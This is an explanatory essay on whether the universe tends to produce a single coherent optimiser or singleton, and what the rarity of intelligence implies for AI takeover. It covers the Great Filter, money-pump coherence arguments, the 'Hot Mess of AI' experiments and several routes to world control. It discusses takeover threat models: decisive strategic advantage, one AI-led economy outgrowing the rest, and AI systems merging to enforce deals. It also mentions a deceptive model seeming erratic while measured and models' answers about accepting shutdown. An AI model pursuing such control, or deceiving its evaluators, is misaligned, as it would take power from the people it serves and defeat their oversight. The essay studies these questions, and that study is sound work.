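# Whether a Single Coherent Optimiser Is Likely to Arise in the Universe, and What the Rarity of Intelligence Says About AI Takeover

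## The question and the background it needs

An optimiser is a system that reliably steers the world towards a narrow set of outcomes from many different starting conditions. A chess program is an optimiser on the board, because it works towards checkmate from almost any position. Writers on artificial intelligence and the far future have asked whether the universe tends to produce a much stronger optimiser, one that acts on the physical world at large and is *coherent*, meaning that all its choices serve one consistent set of preferences. They have also asked whether such an optimiser would end up without rivals in its region, as what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton.

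People ask this question partly because the sky shows no sign of powerful optimisers. An optimiser with access to space would have uses for matter and energy, so if the universe produced powerful ones easily, parts of the sky should look rearranged by now. Powerful optimisers may well be rare, but whether that is reassuring about an AI takeover on Earth depends on why they are rare. An AI takeover here means an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control of a civilisation against the will of its members.

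### Fermi's question and the Great Filter

Fermi's question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is why no other civilisation has settled Earth, even though the Milky Way is old and has a great many stars. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) turned this puzzle into an argument about humanity's own prospects.

Hanson begins with reasons to expect civilisations to settle other stars. Life on Earth has tended to fill every niche it could reach, and it takes only a few individuals to try a new one. A society whose members are free to act on different views will therefore contain some who leave for other stars, even if most prefer to stay. People who spend their lives in virtual reality would still want matter and energy to run their computers. Hanson estimates a chance of more than one in a thousand that our descendants will begin spreading at close to the speed of light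 within the next million years. He also expects settlement to have visible effects. Settlers who turned a star's asteroids into solar collectors would change the star's spectrum and brightness, and more advanced ones might take whole stars apart. But astronomers can explain the planets, the nearby stars and other galaxies very well by lifeless physical processes. Hanson infers that no expanding civilisation, biological or artificial, has arisen early enough and near enough to have reached us by now.

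He then lists the stages on the way from dead matter to such an expansion, and adds that the list is not complete:

1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that copies itself, such as the molecule RNA
3. simple single cells
4. complex single cells, the kind from which plants and animals descend
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. animals with big brains that use tools
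8. the present human stage
9. expansion across space

Biologists have plausible accounts of the early stages in which no stage looks especially improbable, and technological optimists have a plausible account of the last stage. Together, these accounts imply a universe full of expanding civilisations. We see none, so at least one account must be wrong. Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes a lifeless planet so unlikely to produce an expanding civilisation. The filter is early if it comes before our stage and late if it comes after.

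The filter has to be enormous, and Hanson illustrates how it might add up. He supposes that a civilisation must pass about nine difficult biological steps, have the right sort of planet and avoid destroying itself, and he gives each of these eleven requirements a chance of one in a hundred. For a biological step, this corresponds to an expected wait of about thirty billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. In *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) multiply the eleven factors to get 10⁻²² per star. With roughly 10²² stars in the observable universe, the expected number of expanding civilisations is about one. The eleven factors need not be equal. Hanson guesses that most of the difficulty lies in biology, but he worries about the share that belongs to the step still ahead of us.

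This worry means that finding life on Mars that had started independently of life on Earth would be bad news. The early stages would look easy, so more of the filter would have to lie later, possibly ahead of us. Bostrom therefore wrote in a 2008 article, which Wilman and colleagues quote, "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit."

Some astronomers reject this whole argument because the search for other civilisations has barely begun. Wilman and colleagues reply that Hanson's last stage is an expansion so large that astronomers would already have noticed it. This reply works only for expanding civilisations. Signs of technology like Earth's present ones are hard to detect across interstellar distances, so our failure to find any is weak evidence about how many societies have reached our stage and not expanded. This matters a good deal because those societies are in our position.

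### How much universe there is

Any estimate of how often something happens in the universe needs a count of the places where it could happen. *How many stars are in the Milky Way?* cites an estimate of 100 to 400 billion from Jos de Bruijne, a scientist on the European Space Agency's Gaia mission. The range is wide because most of these stars have never been counted. Gaia has observed about two billion, according to ESA's *How many stars are there in the Universe*, and astronomers infer the rest by modelling the galaxy's mass, only a few per cent of which is stars.

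The observable universe is the region from which light has had time to reach us. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives its radius as 46.4 billion light years. The radius is much larger than 13.8 billion light years, even though the Big Bang was 13.8 billion years ago, because space has stretched while the light was travelling. Ord estimates that the region holds about 400 billion galaxies today. *New Synoptic Observations of the Cosmic Optical Background with New Horizons* (Postman, Lauer and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of almost a trillion galaxies that have formed within our horizon, and a widely repeated estimate from Hubble images is two trillion. Much of the difference comes from which galaxies are counted. Science News' *Cosmic census of galaxies updated to 2 trillion* explains that the two trillion includes galaxies that no longer exist, many of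 them small ones that have since merged. That estimate also relies on a model of galaxies too faint for Hubble to see, which make up about 90% of the total.

The New Horizons spacecraft's measurements limit the total light from galaxies but not their number, according to a correction in the Space Telescope Science Institute's *New Horizons Spacecraft Answers Question* (2021). The popular claim that they rule out two trillion galaxies is therefore mistaken.

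The reachable universe is much smaller. It is the region that something leaving Earth now at nearly the speed of light could ever get to. To see why it is smaller, picture the galaxies as fixed points on a grid that stretches as space expands, and measure all distances by the grid's present size. Light keeps its speed, but the squares of the grid grow, so a ray needs longer and longer to cross each one. If expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model implies, the ray slows down on the grid so much that it covers only a finite distance in infinite time. Ord calculates that light released at the Big Bang could cross 62.9 billion light years of grid and no more. It has already crossed 46.4 billion, the radius of the observable universe. The remainder is the radius of the reachable universe:

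62.9 − 46.4 = 16.5 billion light years.

Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, and (16.5 / 46.4)³ is about 0.045, so less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe are within reach. That is about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. An older calculation in *A Map of the Universe* put the number of stars our radio signals could ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹, out of 6 × 10²² in the observable universe. The uncertainty in the number of stars, a factor of ten or more, is small compared with the uncertainty about how often a planet produces intelligent life.

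The reachable region loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion of its volume. Travelling slowly reduces what can be reached far more than leaving late does. Ships that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter in the region. All these figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the unknown "dark energy" behind the acceleration keeps a constant density. Ord notes that the limit on reachable galaxies would disappear if the acceleration did not last.

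Evidence of other civilisations could come only from within the observable universe. An optimiser from Earth could take over at most the reachable universe, which extends 16.5 billion light years from Earth. Likewise, what a distant civilisation does from now on can affect Earth only if that civilisation lies within the same distance.

### Evidence from our own existence

Life arose on Earth and produced a technological civilisation, a society able to build radio telescopes and computers. This evidence doesn't seem to depend on any of this astronomy, and it might suggest that such things happen fairly easily.

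The fact that life arose on our planet does not show how common life is, at least not in any simple way. Imagine two universes, each with 10²⁰ habitable planets. Life starts on one in ten of these planets in the first universe, but on only ten planets in the second. On one of those ten, somebody eventually wonders how common life is and observes that it arose on their home planet. Everyone who wonders about it in the first universe observes the same thing, so none of them can use this observation to work out which universe they live in.

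Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, defines an observation selection effect as a correlation between some property of a thing and the presence of an observer. He points out that even if intelligence required a long run of very unlikely coincidences, every intelligent species would find the entire run in its own past. He compares this to the work of Abraham Wald, a statistician who advised on aircraft armour in the Second World War. Wald recommended adding armour where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

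Bayesian updating makes the point exact. Before looking at a piece of evidence, one gives each hypothesis a *prior* probability. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The probability after taking the evidence into account is the *posterior*, and in terms of odds the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

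Suppose someone thinks it a thousand times more probable that life is rare (it starts on one suitable planet in a million) than that it is common (one in ten). They were certain to find that life had arisen on their own planet either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Now suppose a probe finds life of independent origin on another planet, which they could have observed even if it were lifeless. The ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.000001, or 100,000, so odds of a thousand to one against common life become a hundred to one in favour. If the probe had found a dead planet, the ratio would have been about 0.9 and the odds would hardly have changed. On these numbers, a sterile Mars should encourage Bostrom only a little, while finding independent life there should change his view completely.

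Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence has a ratio of exactly 1. A universe with more life has more observers, so finding oneself to be an observer may be evidence for it. The two leading rules, the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption, give different answers.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Talk about whether "powerful optimisers are rare" tends to run together three probabilities, and each can be large while the others are small.

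- *q* is the chance that a habitable planet yields a technological civilisation.
- *a* is the chance that such a civilisation produces an expanding optimiser, one that spreads to other stars and keeps spreading.
- *s* is the chance that this optimiser is the only one in its domain.

With *N* habitable planets, the expected number of optimisers that have a domain to themselves is

*N* × *q* × *a* × *s*.

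This example uses the illustrative values *N* = 10²⁰, *q* = 10⁻¹⁸, *a* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.5. This value of *N* would mean that between one in a thousand and one in ten of the stars within our reach have a habitable planet. The planets then yield 100 civilisations, of which 10 produce an expanding optimiser, and 5 of those optimisers have no rival. The table compares this case with two others in which expanding optimisers are a million times rarer.

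| | *q* = 10⁻¹⁸, *a* = 0.1 | *q* = 10⁻²⁴, *a* = 0.1 | *q* = 10⁻¹⁸, *a* = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected civilisations | 100 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Expected expanding optimisers | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Expected optimisers without a rival | 5 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| Chance that a given civilisation produces an expanding optimiser | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 |

In the middle column, civilisations are so rare that the expected number of unrivalled optimisers falls to 5 in a million, but *a* is still 0.1. A civilisation that exists has already had the luck that *q* measures, so the danger it faces depends on *a*. We could be such a civilisation even if the expected number of civilisations is only one in ten thousand. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can reach, so civilisations may still arise in places, and anyone who asks the question necessarily lives in one.

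The right-hand column has the same tiny number of expanding optimisers, but there civilisations are fairly common and almost none of them ever produces anything that spreads. In Hanson's terms, this is a late filter, whereas the middle column has an early one. An astronomer would most probably see no expanding optimiser in either case, even though a given civilisation is a million times more likely to produce one in the middle column.

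The risk of an AI takeover is different from *a*. A civilisation might build an expanding optimiser and keep it under control, and an AI system might overthrow its makers and then never leave the planet. But takeover by an AI that then expands is one way *a* can be large, and a small *q* does not by itself make such a takeover less likely. An argument from the rarity of intelligence to safety on Earth therefore needs a further premise connecting *q* to *a*. One candidate is that whatever makes intelligence hard for evolution to produce also makes it hard for engineers to build. The rest of this report depends on whether any evidence supports a connection between *q* and *a*.

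## What a globally coherent optimiser would be

How likely a civilisation is to produce an expanding optimiser depends on what counts as one. The machine people fear has great power to steer the world, pursues a goal, never works against itself and has no rival able to stop it. A system can have some of these properties without the others, and much of the disagreement about AI takeover is over whether more capable systems tend to acquire all of them.

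### Optimisers, agents and singletons

An optimiser is defined only by its results. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point only just qualifies, because a finger can stop it. Stronger optimisers reach their outcome despite more kinds of interference.

A goal-directed agent is an optimiser that chooses actions based on what it expects them to cause. If something blocks its usual way of reaching a goal, it looks for another. A machine can be useful without this ability. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a housekeeping machine made entirely of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The machine might tidy a house reliably, but we should not expect it to discover a new way of tidying.

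Coherence concerns how an agent's choices fit together, while being a singleton depends on the agent's position relative to others. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain. A world government would not count if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. Several singletons could exist at once, provided they were too far apart to affect one another.

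The table applies these definitions to seven cases.

| | Optimiser | Goal-directed agent | Coherent | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | weakly | no | trivially | no |
| Natural selection | yes | no | no | no |
| Market | yes | no | no | no |
| Corporation | yes | mostly | partly | no |
| Democratic world government | yes | mostly | not necessarily | if it has no rival within reach |
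| Paperclip maximiser | yes | yes | yes | if it has no rival within reach |
| A million copies of one AI | yes | each copy may be | if the copies share a goal | if they also have no rival |

Grace places a thermostat at the bottom of a scale. It keeps a room warm through changes in the weather but does nothing about an open window. A thermostat that also opens and closes the windows is higher up, and a system near the top pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at the right temperature.

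Natural selection has produced eyes and wings without representing a goal. It also doesn't push in one consistent direction. It makes cheetahs better at catching gazelles and gazelles better at escaping cheetahs. Among side-blotched lizards, males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and selection favours each colour in turn. Orange-throated males drive off blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males sneak past orange-throated ones to mate. Whichever colour is common, another spreads at its expense, so no fixed ranking of the three describes what selection favours.

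A market moves goods to the people who will pay most for them, and it adjusts quickly when a harvest fails. But it supplies both cigarettes to smokers and nicotine patches to people trying to quit. Under textbook conditions, a market's outcome maximises a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction, but the weights depend on who owns what, so they shift whenever wealth changes hands. A corporation is closer to an agent because it has managers who make plans, although its departments often work against each other.

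A world government shows how little the idea of a singleton requires. Bostrom's examples include a democratic republic whose inhabitants pursue all sorts of goals of their own and elect the people who decide. They also include a superintelligent machine that only enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and that its inhabitants hardly notice. Neither has to maximise anything. A democratic singleton need not even have consistent preferences. Suppose three equal blocs of voters must decide whether the Moon should be a park, a mine or a city:

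- the first bloc ranks them park, mine, city
- the second ranks them mine, city, park
- the third ranks them city, park, mine

Two blocs out of three prefer a park to a mine, two prefer a mine to a city, and two prefer a city to a park. The majority's preferences are therefore circular, as selection is among the lizards. The EA Forum's entry on singletons requires humanity to behave "roughly like a coherent agent", but this has to mean something weaker than having one consistent set of preferences. According to Bostrom, the feature all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races, and a government could do that even if it had circular preferences about the Moon.

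The paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips that exist. Its coherence does not depend on how much power it has. If its makers kept it on one isolated computer, it would still be coherent but would not be a singleton.

Whether a million copies of one AI can act as one agent depends on what their goal refers to. If each copy's goal is for the world to contain more paperclips, the copies share a goal and can act as one agent. If each copy's goal is to own more paperclips itself, the copies are rivals even though they run the same program. Copies of a model that take instructions from different users may have no goal in common.

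A globally coherent optimiser is a goal-directed agent with consistent preferences that is also a singleton. The quantity *a* requires less than this, since a democracy that spread from star to star would count towards it, and so would self-copying machines with no common purpose. Coherence still matters to the risk of takeover, because many writers expect capable AI systems to become coherent and coherent systems to seek control.

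### The argument from the money pump

The usual case for expecting coherence relies on expected utility. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a number, its utility, and always chooses the option with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability. Such an agent would pass up a sure outcome worth 4 for an even chance of 10 or nothing, because the gamble averages 5. The argument has four steps:

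1. If an agent's preferences break certain conditions, a trader can lead it to a sure loss through a series of trades, each of which it accepts willingly.
2. Sure losses get in the way of almost any goal, so developers, competitors or the agent itself will tend to remove the flaws that cause them.
3. Sufficiently capable agents will therefore satisfy the conditions.
4. Any agent that satisfies them acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

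The last step is a mathematical theorem, and its standard version has four conditions. *Completeness* requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. *Continuity* requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. *Independence* requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option.

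The best-known money pump exploits preferences that violate transitivity. For example, an agent that starts with a coffee and 100 pence might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, each by enough to pay a penny for the swap.

| Trade | The agent then holds |
|---|---|
| coffee and a penny for tea | tea and 99p |
| tea and a penny for juice | juice and 98p |
| juice and a penny for coffee | coffee and 97p |

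The agent liked every trade, but it has ended up with the coffee it started with and three pence less. After 33 rounds it has its coffee and one penny. With a fee *f* and starting money *M*, it can afford *M*/(3*f*) rounds, rounded down. No utilities could describe these preferences, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than juice, and juice a higher number than tea.

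An agent with circular preferences can lose money even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Someone who always prefers the next of three towns in a cycle to the one they live in will keep paying to move. An agent with foresight might see this coming and refuse the first trade, but that supports the argument, because the agent has then stopped acting on its circular preferences.

### What the argument leaves out

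One objection is that *some* utility function fits any behaviour. If the exact history of everything a system does over its whole existence has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0, then the system maximises its utility. Even a rock meets this standard. Similarly, the agent in the money pump may be consistent if it enjoys swapping drinks. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which appears on the Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page, is the best-known statement of this objection.

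Defenders can reply that the theorem has content once we restrict what the utilities may depend on. If the utilities depend only on which drink the agent ends up with and how much money it has, the pump exposes a real inconsistency. The mathematics seems right to me, but the restriction is an extra assumption about what the agent cares about, and avoiding sure losses doesn't establish that assumption.

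The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the argument's first step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either be representable as an expected-utility maximiser or risk choosing a strategy when a better one was available, though people often cite theorems for this claim. An agent can avoid that risk while violating completeness, the requirement that it either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a painting and a violin, and still has none when a penny is taken off the painting's side. If it were indifferent, losing the penny would make it prefer the violin. The agent might swap the painting for the violin, and then the violin for the painting minus a penny, which is a sure loss. But it can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has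 already turned down. Having given up the painting, it then refuses the painting minus a penny, even though it still doesn't rank the painting against the violin.

One commenter on Thornley's post replied that he would need a more compelling case against completeness itself. Under the protective rule, an agent that has swapped its painting for the violin then behaves as if it preferred the violin to the painting minus a penny, so its choices come to look more like those of an agent with a full ranking. How closely they match depends on which choices the agent faces, and they may never match completely.

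No true money pump supports continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, however tiny. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it does not face a certain loss. According to Harris's summary of *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Adam Bales rejects three steps of the argument: that AI will necessarily avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict what an expected-utility maximiser would do. His first objection is plausible, since people run governments and laboratories with preferences that a patient trader could exploit.

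Grace accepts that there is some pressure towards coherence and asks where it leads. An agent that notices a flaw in its preferences has to repair it using the same flawed preferences. In her example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it ranks oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, which leaves it as inconsistent as before. She guesses that failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but says she doesn't know.

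She also points out that a consistent agent need not want unlimited resources. Its utility function might be easy to satisfy or concern only the near future, like that of an agent that wants one cup of tea by noon. The usual reply is that such an agent could still use more resources to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. It would do so only if this sacrificed nothing it valued and it had no simpler way to be sure, so the reply holds for only some modest goals. Grace agrees that for many more ambitious goals, maximisers would come into conflict. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could settle on red cubes, but they would still compete for the energy to make them.

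Commercial pressure can also push towards or away from coherence. Customers want systems that can work out for themselves how to reach an objective, but if strong maximisers tend to do damage whenever someone states the objective slightly wrongly, customers have a reason to prefer something weaker. Grace therefore treats the strength of the pressure towards coherence as an empirical question, and researchers have begun to collect evidence on it.

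### Whether more capable AI systems act more coherently

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess" theory, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and made an early attempt to test it with a survey. He recruited 14 scientists to fill 15 roles. Four listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five sorted these entities by intelligence and six by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour. He did not tell the scientists his hypothesis, and none of them judged both qualities.

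In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, the entities ranked higher for intelligence were ranked lower for coherence, and this held within each of three groups: living creatures, organisations and AI models. But the raters largely agreed about intelligence and disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have had different ideas of what coherence meant. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested another explanation, that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but people understand less of what it is doing.

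A less coherent system would not necessarily be less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests thinking of an agent's effective power as its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies consistently. An agent with 10 units of capability that applies 80% of them has an effective power of 8, while one with 100 units that applies only 30% has 30. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a forum copy of his post, pointed out that incoherence is reassuring only if we also assume that an agent must be more coherent than another to harm it. Humans have driven many simpler animals to extinction, so that assumption looks false. *Notes on "the hot mess theory of AI misalignment"* proposes asking instead how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

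Three years later Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same question many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when every error is the same, to 1, when errors follow no pattern.

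The coding measure is the easiest example. Suppose a model writes a program 30 times, and each program either passes a test (1) or fails it (0).

| Passes out of 30 | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

On a single test like this, error-incoherence is the pass rate. The model that nearly always succeeds scores highest, because its few failures are exceptions to what it usually does. A high score therefore reflects the kind of errors a model makes, and the model may make very few.

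Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open models from the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 real programming problems, and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. They collected at least 30 answers to almost every question. On one shutdown question, which they chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers almost every time.

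Their firmest result is that errors become more incoherent as models reason for longer or take more actions, which held for every model and kind of task. Harder questions call for more reasoning, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but were right about as often. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* offers an explanation that is unrelated to the models and that this comparison cannot rule out. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the available answers, while a long chain could justify any of them.

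The results for model size are mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers describe the rise as noisy. They found a clearer trend in small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, that they trained to imitate each step of a simple optimiser moving towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

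Averaging *E* answers divides their variance, or scatter, by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. Experiments confirmed this for groups of up to 32 answers. If variance made up half of the original error, averaging 32 answers would reduce it to about 3% of the remaining error. An agent acting in the world often can't average its actions this way, because it can't undo one and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence is not what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1 but would hardly ever go wrong. Another commenter noted that random play is the best strategy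 in some games, and that it could score as incoherent.

One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments on RobertM's post that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The authors revised their blog post to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. But they defended the method, arguing that patterns in small models have often continued in much larger ones, and that an AI secretly pursuing its own goal would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. RobertM told another commenter that a deceptive system could look friendly and erratic for as long as anyone was measuring it.

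The experiments give some reason to doubt that making models larger with present methods also turns them into single-minded maximisers. However, they date from the summer of 2025 and cover tasks with a known right answer, so they don't test whether a newer system would hold to a goal of its own over months of work. Hägele and colleagues also separate two sources of bias. A model may fail to learn the objective that its developers trained it on, or the developers may have trained it on the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that as models improve and other sources of error shrink, the wrong objective would account for most of the error that remains. Such a system would reliably pursue the wrong objective, and the paperclip maximiser is the extreme case of that danger.

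## Whether one agent could gain and keep control of a world or a galaxy

An AI system that reliably pursues the wrong objective does limited damage while somebody else is strong enough to stop it. The quantity *s* is the chance that an expanding optimiser has no such rival in its domain. The optimiser must first gain control, probably in competition with others over years or decades, and then keep it, perhaps for billions of years.

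### A lead that becomes decisive

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the best-known argument that a single AI project could take over the world. He says that an actor has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether a lead is decisive depends largely on how long the *takeoff* lasts, meaning AI's transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish a two-week takeoff before the rival started, but the two would go through a twenty-year takeoff almost side by side.

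An agent with such an advantage may not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. But governments have to consider casualties, public opinion and officers who might refuse orders. Bostrom argues that an AI would have fewer reasons to hold back.

A lead might also bring control without a war. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has explored this possibility. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the argument starts from the fact that ordinary exponential growth preserves ratios: an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size. If AI systems and robots did all the work, however, an economy could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Bigger economies would then grow faster. When the growth rate is proportional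 to size, an economy that starts at *Y*₀ reaches, after time *t*,

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *k* sets the pace. The table applies this to two blocs that start with 60 and 40 units of output and do not trade. It measures time as a fraction of the time at which the formula gives the larger bloc infinite output.

| Time elapsed | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
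| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Physical limits must eventually end this kind of growth. The larger bloc gets nearly everything only if those limits are far above its starting output. In this example, its output must grow a hundredfold before its share reaches 98%.

Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading, everyone else could form a bloc three times its size. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought considers it plausible that a country leading in AI could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Breaking off trade would be expensive,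 since no country can make advanced chips alone, but an economy that doubled every few months would soon recover.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. The leader has to discover each technology, while everyone else can buy the product, take it apart or hire people who know how it works. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside any one country. If American AI companies compete to advise German manufacturers, the new robots will be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, or an alliance might, by extending its export controls on AI chips.

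One commenter on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a LessWrong copy of the piece, expects leaks to stop once AI systems do all the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That condition would be hard to meet, because rivals who foresaw this would have strong reason to attack early.

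Economic dominance also doesn't guarantee control. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. A leader with 95% of the world's output might still have to negotiate with whoever produced the other 5%, and would need a defence against their weapons before it could become a singleton.

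### The race for the Solar System

If nobody gains control on Earth, someone might still gain it by capturing the Sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches Earth, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that whoever captured the rest could come to dominate other countries without using force. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, describes how a small lead might grow as machines turn asteroids into solar collectors, which then power more mining. In the post's example, an actor who spends $500 million on the first collectors has 80 times as many after four years, so a rival who starts then must spend $40 billion to catch up.

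The example depends on the rival waiting four years. A commenter on the post objects that anyone with the same technology would start at once, because waiting even a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow for a century. Another points out that most of the necessary machines do not exist and that a programme large enough to develop them would be hard to hide. The first mover is therefore likely to gain a large lead only if it can keep others from starting. In a discussion for Forethought, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson consider whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space. They explain why it could have about 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying, and discuss how rivals might fight back.

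### Why growth may stay spread out

Hanson has long doubted that one project could pull so far ahead. In a 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, made in different places and spread by trade and imitation. Neither the inventors of farming nor the first factory owners gained control of the world. Britain gained an empire from industrialising first, but other countries caught up within about a century.

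The philosopher Magnus Vinding reaches a similar conclusion in *Reflections on Intelligence* by asking where human power comes from. Nobody can make a computer chip alone, because it takes miners, chemists, machine builders and power stations, and each of these depends on thousands of other trades. A machine that is cleverer than any individual human is not necessarily more capable than the whole economy, and it needs much of what that economy does to improve its own hardware. Vinding therefore expects AI to speed up growth across society without enabling one system to outpace everyone else.

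The disagreement depends on how much of the world's productive ability one actor could control. A data centre running a million copies of an expert AI might replace much of the knowledge now spread across companies and universities, which weakens Hanson's and Vinding's case. But it wouldn't replace mines and factories, which take time to build and stand on land that other people control. A project with a large lead in software might therefore still depend on its rivals.

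### Agreement and merger

A singleton could also form because everyone agrees to it. In the essay that introduced the term, Bostrom argues that history has moved in this direction, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nations, which now join international organisations. Assadi extends the pattern to biology, where single cells came first, then many-celled organisms, then animals that live in groups.

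But no state has ever ruled the whole world, as Assadi also notes, and no organism has absorbed all the others. The trend has sometimes reversed. The United Nations had 51 members when it began and has 193 today, mainly because empires broke up. The trend gives some reason to expect larger units, but we can't infer from it that they will keep growing until only one is left.

The better argument for agreement is that fighting is wasteful. Suppose two powers are competing for 100 units of resources, and the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 units. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 units to the stronger power and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to the weaker. Both would prefer to split the resources 60 to 40.

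They may still fight, because neither can guarantee that it will keep the deal later. If the extra resources raised the stronger power's chance of winning to 80%, attacking would be worth 64 units to it, more than the 60 it had accepted. The weaker power could then expect only 16 from the war. It can foresee this, so it prefers to fight now, while fighting is still worth 32. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Assadi describes several possible remedies, including deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks the treaty, and robots that the two sides build together to enforce it.

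Advanced AI systems might go further and merge. Two systems with different goals could build a successor that gives 60% of the weight to one goal and 40% to the other, hand over all their resources to it and shut themselves down. Neither side would remain to break the deal. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests a version for countries, in which both sides rebuild their armies and police from AI systems and robots that enforce the treaty. Such a merger would produce a single decision-maker even if no one had a decisive advantage. It might also leave out people who had nothing to bargain with.

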